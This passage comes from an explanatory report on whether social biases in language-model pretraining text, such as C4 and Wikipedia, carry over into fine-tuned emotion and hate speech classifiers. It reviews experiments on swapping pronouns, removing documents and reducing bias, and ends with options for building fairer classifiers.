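Part of this change may come from the prompts, because the pretrained model completed sentences while the assistants answered questions. The later training data probably mattered too, but a simple count of male and female terms would have predicted their effect badly. The examples used to train the first assistant still contained more male terms than female ones (61% to 39%), but Thaler and colleagues suggest that they reduced the bias because they were more balanced than the pretraining text. The second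 assistant also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Male terms were more common in both, but the imbalance was greater in the rejected answers, which may have pushed the model towards mentioning women.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in the newer OLMo 3. When the prompt didn't specify a character's gender, each later stage of training made the model more likely to choose a woman. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the examples used for the first of these stages, too small a difference to explain the size of the change.

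These results concern gender stereotypes, and an assistant's training differs from fine-tuning on labelled tweets, but they show that a strong link between a pretrained model's bias and its pretraining text can largely disappear in the finished system. BERT or T5 may therefore have learned emotion imbalances from its pretraining text even if the finished classifier's predictions match that text only weakly.

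### Positive and negative words in C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared sentiment in C4, T5's main pretraining source, with the answers of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5. It used 294,000 questions, each about people from two of 15 ethnic groups. In one, an Arab woman takes classes with a Jewish woman, and the question is "Who was a bad driver?" The description doesn't give the answer, but the model has to choose one of the two.

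Each negative question has a positive counterpart. A group gets a point if the model chooses it for a positive question or chooses the other group for a negative one. "Jewish" scored highest, at 67.1%, while "Arab" scored 37.0% and "African" 36.6%. "White" scored 56.5% and "Black" 39.3%.

Dodge and colleagues then counted positive and negative words in the C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive in the "Jewish" paragraphs and 65.7% in the "Arab" paragraphs. This difference is in the same direction as the model's bias, but its size depends on the word list. It is 7.5 percentage points with the list that Dodge and colleagues trust most, and 2.0 and 1.4 points with two others.

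The gap also varies between news sources within C4:

| Source | Positive words near "Jewish" | Positive words near "Arab" |
|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% |
| The New York Times | 74.0% | 69.5% |
| Al Jazeera | 42.5% | 42.8% |

Al Jazeera's articles use far more negative words around both groups, possibly because many of them cover wars, but the share is almost the same for each group. A gap can arise in the whole collection even if every source is this balanced. Suppose one source has 74% positive words near both groups and another has 42%. If 90% of the words near "Jewish" come from the first source but only 70% of those near "Arab" do, the overall shares are 70.8% positive for "Jewish" and 64.4% for "Arab". A model could still learn this difference, but the difference would reflect the topics in which each group appears more than any hostility in the writing.

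The comparison covers only two groups, so the text and the model would favor the same one half the time even if the text had no influence on the model. Dodge and colleagues also chose this pair because UnifiedQA treated the two groups so differently. The model's additional training on questions and answers could have contributed to its bias as well. A comparison across all 15 groups would be much more convincing.

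The positive result for "Jewish" doesn't necessarily contradict the emotion counts, in which Jewish terms had the highest share of anger and much less joy than Christian terms. Dodge and colleagues compared "Jewish" with "Arab", not "Christian", and they searched for that single word rather than a long list of related terms.

### Sentiment towards nationalities in BERT

*Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study to the question of emotions. It measured sentiment towards 30 nationalities and ethnic groups in BERT and in its pretraining text, Wikipedia and BooksCorpus.

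They kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained a small classifier on its output to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The roughly 3,500 training sentences followed templates such as "This experience is making me feel happy" and mentioned no nationality. The classifier then scored sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral", and they subtracted its score for the same sentence with a mask symbol in place of "Syrian". A negative result means that the classifier rated the sentence as less positive with the nationality than with the mask.

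Köksal and colleagues used a separate sentiment model to rate sentences in the pretraining text that mention each group. They hid the group's name so that the rating depended on the rest of the sentence. Average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.55 for "Syrian" to 0.72 for "American", "Brazilian" and "Filipino".

The two measures have a correlation of 0.59, so the tone of the text accounts for about a third of the variation in BERT's scores. "Arab" is one clear exception. The sentences that mention it have an average rating of 0.64, close to the average for all groups, but BERT's score for the word is −0.38, the second lowest. Leaving out "Turk", which has the lowest score (−0.48), reduces the correlation only to about 0.54, according to a new calculation from the published table.

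Köksal and colleagues write that their result "strongly" suggests a causal relationship. Their method rules out the main rival explanation for the emotion results, because the classifier could not have learned anything about nationalities from its labelled examples. The differences must come from BERT or from the test sentences. But BERT could have learned them from a feature of its pretraining text other than the tone of the sentences that mention a group. For example, it might connect "Syrian" with war because both words appear near the same place names.

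The researchers also tested models trained on other languages. In the same sentence about a neutral person, a Turkish model gave "Turkish" a score of 0.16 and "Greek" −0.17, while a Dutch model gave them −0.40 and 0.40. We would expect this reversal if models learn attitudes from the text of their own language, and the wording of the test can't easily explain it.

### Word frequency as a rival explanation

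A model could also treat two groups differently because one appears less often in its pretraining text, even if both appear alongside the same emotions. The model can adjust its representation of a name each time that name appears in pretraining, so it learns less about rare names.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, tested this idea on smaller versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They counted 3,757 American first names in copies or reconstructions of the models' pretraining text. This table shows the median number of appearances for four of the eight groups they compared:

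| Text | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 3,074 | 2,644 | 1,191 | 578 |
| Wikipedia | 28,455 | 21,857 | 5,968 | 1,566 |
| OpenWebText | 13,593 | 12,138 | 2,142 | 1,034 |
| C4 | 163,014 | 125,743 | 41,710 | 16,843 |

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether frequency affects how the models represent a name. They took 1,000 Reddit comments containing "Taylor" and replaced it with each of the other names. In all four models, the rarer a name was, the less its representation changed from one comment to the next, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.76. The models seem to use context less when a name is rare.

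Wolfe and Caliskan attributed this to overfitting, in which the models rely too heavily on the few contexts where they have seen a rare name. Part of their evidence was that the representations of rare names changed more between the first layer and later ones. Wolfe (2022) withdrew that result in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* after finding a coding error. This weakens the case for overfitting but does not affect the finding about context.

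They also measured how closely the models associate names with pleasant and unpleasant words, which is a test of sentiment, and women's names with careers and family, which is a test of stereotypes. These are the correlations with a name's frequency:

| Association | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white names and pleasantness, 25-word lists | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
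| Non-white names and pleasantness, 8-word lists | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Women's names and career rather than family | −0.553 | 0.065 | 0.063 | −0.333 |

In BERT, rarer non-white names are less closely associated with pleasant words, but only on the longer lists. T5 shows a weaker correlation on the shorter lists. For women's names, BERT shows the opposite pattern, with common names more closely associated with family than rare ones. More frequent mentions of a name may therefore strengthen a stereotype, so adding mentions of a group wouldn't necessarily reduce bias.

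Other work also suggests that frequency matters. Jeoung et al. (2023), in *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models*, found that a name's frequency directly affects a model's predictions, with rarer names leading to different answers. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) examines an older method that gives each word a single fixed representation. It found that changing a word's frequency while keeping the same mix of neighbouring words could substantially change the measured gender or ethnic bias.

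Newer models show a similar preference. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had to choose between two names generally favoured popular and stereotypically white ones. Popularity had more influence than race, but gender, age and the order of the names mattered more than either. A popular name isn't always common in the training text, so this is only indirect evidence about frequency.

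EEC scores are mostly higher for European American names, whatever the emotion. Frequency in pretraining text fits this pattern better than it fits T5's higher anger intensity for African Americans on CSP.

However, a typical Black man's name is almost as common in the pretraining text as a typical white man's. Frequency could explain a racial gap between men's names only if the names in the test are much rarer than the typical ones. Counting how often the 40 first names in the EEC's race pairs appear in that text would show whether they are.

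For nationalities, frequency explains almost none of the variation in BERT's sentiment scores. Köksal and colleagues list how many sentences in BERT's pretraining text mention each group, from about 5,000 for "Argentinian" to 1.55 million for "American". The logarithm of these counts has a correlation of only about 0.06 with BERT's scores, and controlling for frequency barely changes the correlation between the scores and the tone of the text. All these words may be common enough for BERT to learn them well. The same is probably true of "Muslim" and "Christian", so frequency is a more serious rival explanation for the tests with first names than for those with religious terms.

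## What happens to the bias when the training data are changed?

Changing the pretraining text can change how a classifier treats different groups, even if the fine-tuning data stay the same. In the clearest experiment, most of the differences were only a point or two. Labelled data can also produce a bias without any pretraining, so removing one source often leaves much of the bias in place.

Correlations like those that Yahia and colleagues found between stereotypes in text and in models can't show whether the bias comes from the pretraining text or the fine-tuning data, but an experiment can. Suppose a classifier's average fear probability is 0.14 higher for sentences about Muslims than for the same sentences about Christians. Researchers could remove the link between Muslims and fear from the pretraining text, pretrain the model again and fine-tune it on the same tweets. If the gap falls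 to 0.05, the pretraining text caused most of it. If the gap stays at 0.14, something else is enough to produce it.

Repeating all of pretraining is expensive, so researchers usually change only part of the text or alter the pretrained model. The experiments described here tested gender stereotypes, hate speech detection and similar tasks, but none measured anger, fear, joy or sadness. They therefore show how a bias can reach a classifier, but not how much of an emotion bias carries over.

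### Swapping pronouns in the pretraining text

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the last 7% of pretraining for four language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also did this for the last 21%.

They then measured gender stereotypes with a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and with WinoBias, whose sentences each contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." WinoBias tests whether a model more readily connects a pronoun with an occupation when the combination fits a stereotype.

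The swap reduced bias on both tests at every model size. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped combinations to favouring the opposite ones. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

Because only the pronouns differed, this is direct evidence that pretraining text affects bias. But the swap was crude, because changing every "he" to "she" gives a model more examples of both female engineers and female nurses. The average score could therefore fall even if the stereotype grew stronger for some occupations.

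Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more selective change to the pretraining text of OLMo 2. They looked for WinoBias sentences that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun but wrong with the other one. They then found documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences and reversed only the stereotyped pronouns, changing masculine pronouns to feminine for stereotypically male jobs and feminine to masculine for stereotypically female ones.

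They repeated only a short stretch of early pretraining with the changed documents. The percentages in this table refer to the text in that stretch:

| Model | New pronouns | Sentence pairs tested | Documents changed | Word pieces changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Feminine | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Masculine | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Feminine | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Masculine | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

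Changing fewer than one in a hundred word pieces reduced the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences in all four cases, and the gap shrank more in the smaller model.

Nadkarni and colleagues tested the models immediately after training on the changed data, so the effect might have faded during the rest of pretraining. The results for the larger model also come from few sentences. They did run each version three times to guard against chance, since even identical training runs gave slightly different models.

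### Documents that a word count would miss

Even if sentences that mention both a group and an emotion contribute to a bias, a model may learn the same association from other text.

Nadkarni and colleagues tested this idea with facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They selected facts that the models had just learned and replaced the recent documents that mentioned both names in a fact. Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every recent document that mentioned either name, which meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents.

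The models may have learned part of each fact from earlier text, which the researchers left unchanged. The models may also have pieced the facts together from documents that mention only one of the names. An association between Muslims and fear could likewise survive the removal of every sentence that mentions both.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced bias in word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed representation, to individual documents. They measured gender bias by how much more closely science words were associated with male words, and art words with female words, than the reverse.

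Brunet and colleagues estimated mathematically how much the bias would change if each document were removed, because training a new model without each one in turn would have taken far too long. They then removed the documents with the largest estimated effects and trained new models to check the estimates.

In a collection of Simple English Wikipedia articles, removing the ten most influential articles reduced the bias by 40%, while removing ten chosen with a simpler method based on word counts reduced it by 4%. Removing random articles rarely made a significant difference, so the large effect wasn't just a result of having less text.

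The pattern was similar in 20 years of New York Times articles. Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the collection, reduced the bias score of one embedding method from 1.35 to 0.11. Many of the articles that increased the bias were about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or art words, only words with similar meanings, so a count of the test words would have missed them.

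These large effects are partly due to the test, which includes rare words, such as "astronomy" and "hers", whose representations depend on relatively few documents. Changing a model's associations with "she" or "Muslim" would probably take many more documents. Associations with a rare first name might be easier to change, which matters for the EEC's race pairs.

### From partisan text to hate speech detection

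Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested how pretraining text affects a finished classifier. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They first filtered out potentially hateful text with a hate speech classifier, so any effect would have to come mainly from more ordinary political writing.

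To see whether the model itself had changed, researchers measured its agreement with 62 political statements. On a scale from −10 (socially liberal) to 10 (socially conservative), training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. The average change on this scale was 1.60 for Reddit text and 0.64 for news.

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech. These are the scores for hate speech against six groups, where a higher score means better detection:

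| Target | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |

Both versions trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black people, LGBTQ+ people and Muslims. The fine-tuning data were identical, so the difference must come from the additional pretraining or from chance.

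Training on right-leaning Reddit text also slightly reduced overall accuracy, but this can't explain the whole pattern. The classifier trained on right-leaning text scored 1.81 points lower than the one trained on left-leaning text for hate speech against Black people, but 1.73 points higher for hate speech against white people. A classifier that was simply worse should have lost accuracy for both groups.

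The results are less consistent for other groups. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to detect hate speech against dominant groups such as men better, but the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text had the lowest score for men. Many of the differences are about one point, and overall scores varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points between repeated runs.

This is still the most relevant experiment for the emotion classifiers, because it follows the effect of pretraining text all the way to predictions. The effect persisted after fine-tuning on at least 76,736 labelled examples, about nine times as many as Kadan and colleagues used. However, the partisan text came last in pretraining, which may have given it more influence than it would have had earlier.

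### When either source is enough

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it with two classifiers built on RoBERTa. One predicted people's occupations from online biographies with pronouns removed, and the other detected toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

The occupation classifier correctly identified surgeons about 1.3 times as often if their original biographies used "he" rather than "she". Steed and colleagues reduced the gender bias in the pretrained model's word representations, but this difference remained. They also trained classifiers from random parameters, without pretraining. Across the 28 occupations, the pattern of bias was almost the same as with pretraining, with a correlation of 0.93. Those classifiers could only have learned this bias from the labelled biographies.

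For the toxicity classifier, Steed and colleagues looked at comments that mention groups, such as gay or Jewish people. They tested what happened without pretraining, and what happened when they removed every comment mentioning the groups from the fine-tuning data. This table shows how closely the resulting pattern of bias across groups matched that of the original classifier:

| Model | All comments used | Comments mentioning the groups removed |
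|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared when both sources of bias were removed, but much of it remained when only one was. If developers remove a bias from only the pretrained model or only the labelled data, the classifier can still pick it up from the other.

The pretrained classifier even labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learned how people use the word online, including as an insult. The remaining comments may have taught the classifier that certain insults are toxic, but none of them contained "gay", so it would have needed pretraining to connect the word with those insults.

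The correlations compare only the pattern across groups, so the total amount of bias could have changed. The classifier without pretraining was also much less accurate (67% versus 94%), which makes its result harder to interpret.

Steed and colleagues put more emphasis on the fine-tuning data because those data explained more of the differences in bias. This table shows their estimates:

| Classifier | Change | Estimated effect |
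|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Pretrained model's gender gap falls by 0.3 | Women's detection rate relative to men's rises by 0.5% |
| Occupation | Share of "she" biographies rises by 10% | Women's detection rate relative to men's rises by 6.5% |
| Toxicity | Pretrained model's negative sentiment towards a group rises by 0.1 | False alarms rise by 3.7% |
| Toxicity | Share of toxic comments among mentions of a group rises by 10% | False alarms rise by 6.3% |

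The pretrained model affected bias more in toxicity classification than in occupation classification. Emotion classification is probably more like toxicity classification, since both judge the tone of sentences that may name a group.

The emotion classifiers had few labelled tweets that mention certain groups, so their training data resemble the comments after Steed and colleagues removed the group mentions. Pretraining may therefore matter more for these classifiers than for the occupation classifier, which learned from hundreds of thousands of biographies.

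### Does bias inside a model predict bias in use?

Testing a pretrained model for bias can't replace testing the finished classifier. Steed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who found no reliable correlation between bias in word embeddings and bias in the systems that use them. One explanation is that some of the tests for embeddings don't measure bias well.

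Steed and colleagues found correlations in RoBERTa of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity, but most of the correlation disappeared once they accounted for the labelled data.

Steed and colleagues found a correlation after fine-tuning but attributed most of it to the fine-tuning data. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) oversimplifies their results by listing them among the researchers who found no correlation.

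### Why an earlier correction can last

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about correcting a model early. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset with a bias-reduction method, then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on another dataset without that method.

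One of their tests used 25,000 harmless New York Times sentences, each mentioning a group such as Muslims. This table gives the percentage that hate speech classifiers correctly recognised as harmless. The final fine-tuning data came from either Gab, a social network, or Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and the earlier data came from the other.

| Training | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
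| Final dataset only | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Earlier dataset, no bias reduction | 66.7 | 77.0 |
| Earlier dataset, with bias reduction | 75.3 | 81.2 |
| Bias reduction during final fine-tuning | 81.2 | 83.7 |

Reducing bias in the earlier stage helped in both cases, although the Gab results varied widely between runs. Reducing it during the final fine-tuning helped more on this test but made the classifiers worse at detecting hate speech. On Gab, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 49.6 to 43.4, whereas it was 49.9 with the earlier correction.

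The correction didn't always carry over. When Jin and colleagues moved from occupation prediction to working out whom a pronoun refers to, the final model had more gender bias than one without earlier fine-tuning. Trying to reduce several kinds of bias at once also gave mixed results.

Steed and colleagues adjusted the word representations of a pretrained model, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the whole model on labelled examples in which it had to rely less on group terms. This difference may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. Changes from training the whole model this way may be harder for later fine-tuning to undo, especially if the next task is similar.

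The amount of fine-tuning data may matter too. Jin and colleagues' Gab collection has about 27,000 posts, far fewer than the 400,000 biographies that Steed and colleagues used. With more labelled examples, a classifier has more opportunity to relearn a bias.

Steed and colleagues consider their results consistent with Jin and colleagues' findings, since both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite biases from pretraining. However, the success of Jin and colleagues' earlier correction isn't evidence that pretraining text caused the original bias, because they made the correction with labelled data after pretraining had ended.

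### Models that receive instructions instead of fine-tuning

By 2026, a developer may ask a chatbot to name the emotion in a text instead of fine-tuning a model for the task. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't overwrite what the model has already learned.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared biases with and without task instructions in Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when a WinoBias sentence contained a male pronoun rather than a female one. The correlation between results with and without instructions was at least 0.94 across the occupations. For religious bias in a question-answering test, it was at least 0.69.

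The size of the bias can change even when the correlation is high. In the largest Llama model, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points when the prompt explained the task. The model still leaned towards the same gender for most occupations, but less strongly.

Adding examples to the prompt didn't remove the pattern either. Sivakumar and colleagues varied the number of examples from 20 to 100 and how stereotyped they were, but the correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* also reports a strong correlation when the models were prompted to be fair or biased.

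High correlations are partly expected, because the researchers used the same models and the same kind of sentences in both settings. Sivakumar and colleagues say they don't claim a causal link. Most of the models had also been trained on additional data to follow instructions, so the original bias may not have come from pretraining text alone. But the results suggest that a developer can't rely on a carefully worded prompt to make an emotion classifier fair.

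### Building a fairer emotion classifier

Developers should check the fine-tuning data first, because they usually have access to all of it and it is far smaller than the pretraining text. For the emotion classifiers, they would start by counting the emotion labels of the tweets that mention each group, since the word counts are weak evidence of an excess of anger for African Americans.

Balancing the training data may not remove the bias. Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers with "she" and "he", but the pattern of bias hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94). Balancing changes the number of examples for each group but not what they describe. If a developer selects ten angry and ten joyful tweets about Muslims, the angry ones may all be about terrorism and the joyful ones about a football match. The classifier could still learn to connect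 some words about Muslims with anger.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated much of this work with BERT. Balancing the biographies failed again, but removing 75 words closely related to "he" or "she" reduced the bias for every occupation. Such words can reveal a person's gender even in a biography without pronouns.

The paper's advice on changing the fine-tuning data is inconsistent. According to the abstract, slightly changing how often words occur together has a significant effect after pretraining. According to the introduction, changing associations in the data sometimes helps, but only in a model without pretraining. The experiment with the 75 words supports the abstract better, while the toxicity results support the introduction.

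Removing group words is also less suitable for emotion classification. Words like "Muslim" and "woman" will appear in the text the classifier is used on, and if they were absent from fine-tuning, its predictions will depend more on pretraining. A better option may be to add copies of labelled tweets that name a different group. For example, "Jamal is furious about the delay" and "Roger is furious about the delay" would both have the label anger. This gives the groups the same contexts and the same number of examples.

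Developers can also penalise a classifier for relying on group terms during fine-tuning. In one of the methods that Jin and colleagues used, the quantity that training tries to minimise is:

Classification error + α × sum of (effect of each group term)²

The effect is how much removing the term changes the prediction, and α sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the fear score for "The mosque opens at noon" is 0.60 with "mosque" and 0.40 without it. The effect is 0.20, so the penalty is α × 0.20², or α × 0.04. Training then pushes the two scores closer together, whether the association between "mosque" and fear came from pretraining or from the tweets.

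A penalty that is too strong could make the classifier ignore useful information. In "They burned down the mosque", for example, the building matters to the emotion. Developers would therefore need to check accuracy on ordinary tweets as well as the gaps between groups. The method still takes far less computation than repeating pretraining, and developers don't need to know which documents caused the bias.

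Another option is to correct the predictions after fine-tuning. Suppose a classifier gives joy a probability of 0.50 for a sentence about men and 0.30 for the same sentence about women. The developer could use the average, 0.40, for both. This removes the difference for that pair, but it takes more computing time and doesn't work when changing the group makes a sentence nonsensical.

Feng and colleagues combined the predictions of models trained on different political text. Their combined classifier scored 90.2 on one hate speech dataset, compared with 88.8 for the best single model. But combining models often improves accuracy, so a higher overall score doesn't show that the combined classifier was fairer to each group.

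Swapping group terms also won't help with texts that contain none, such as many tweets in African American Vernacular English. In toxicity detection, Jin and colleagues raised the share of such tweets that the final classifier recognised as harmless from 78.8% to 81.2% by correcting the bias before the final stage. Correcting it only in the final stage made the result slightly worse. A developer who wants to avoid false anger labels would therefore need to test the classifier on tweets by African American authors, labelled by people who speak the same variety of English.
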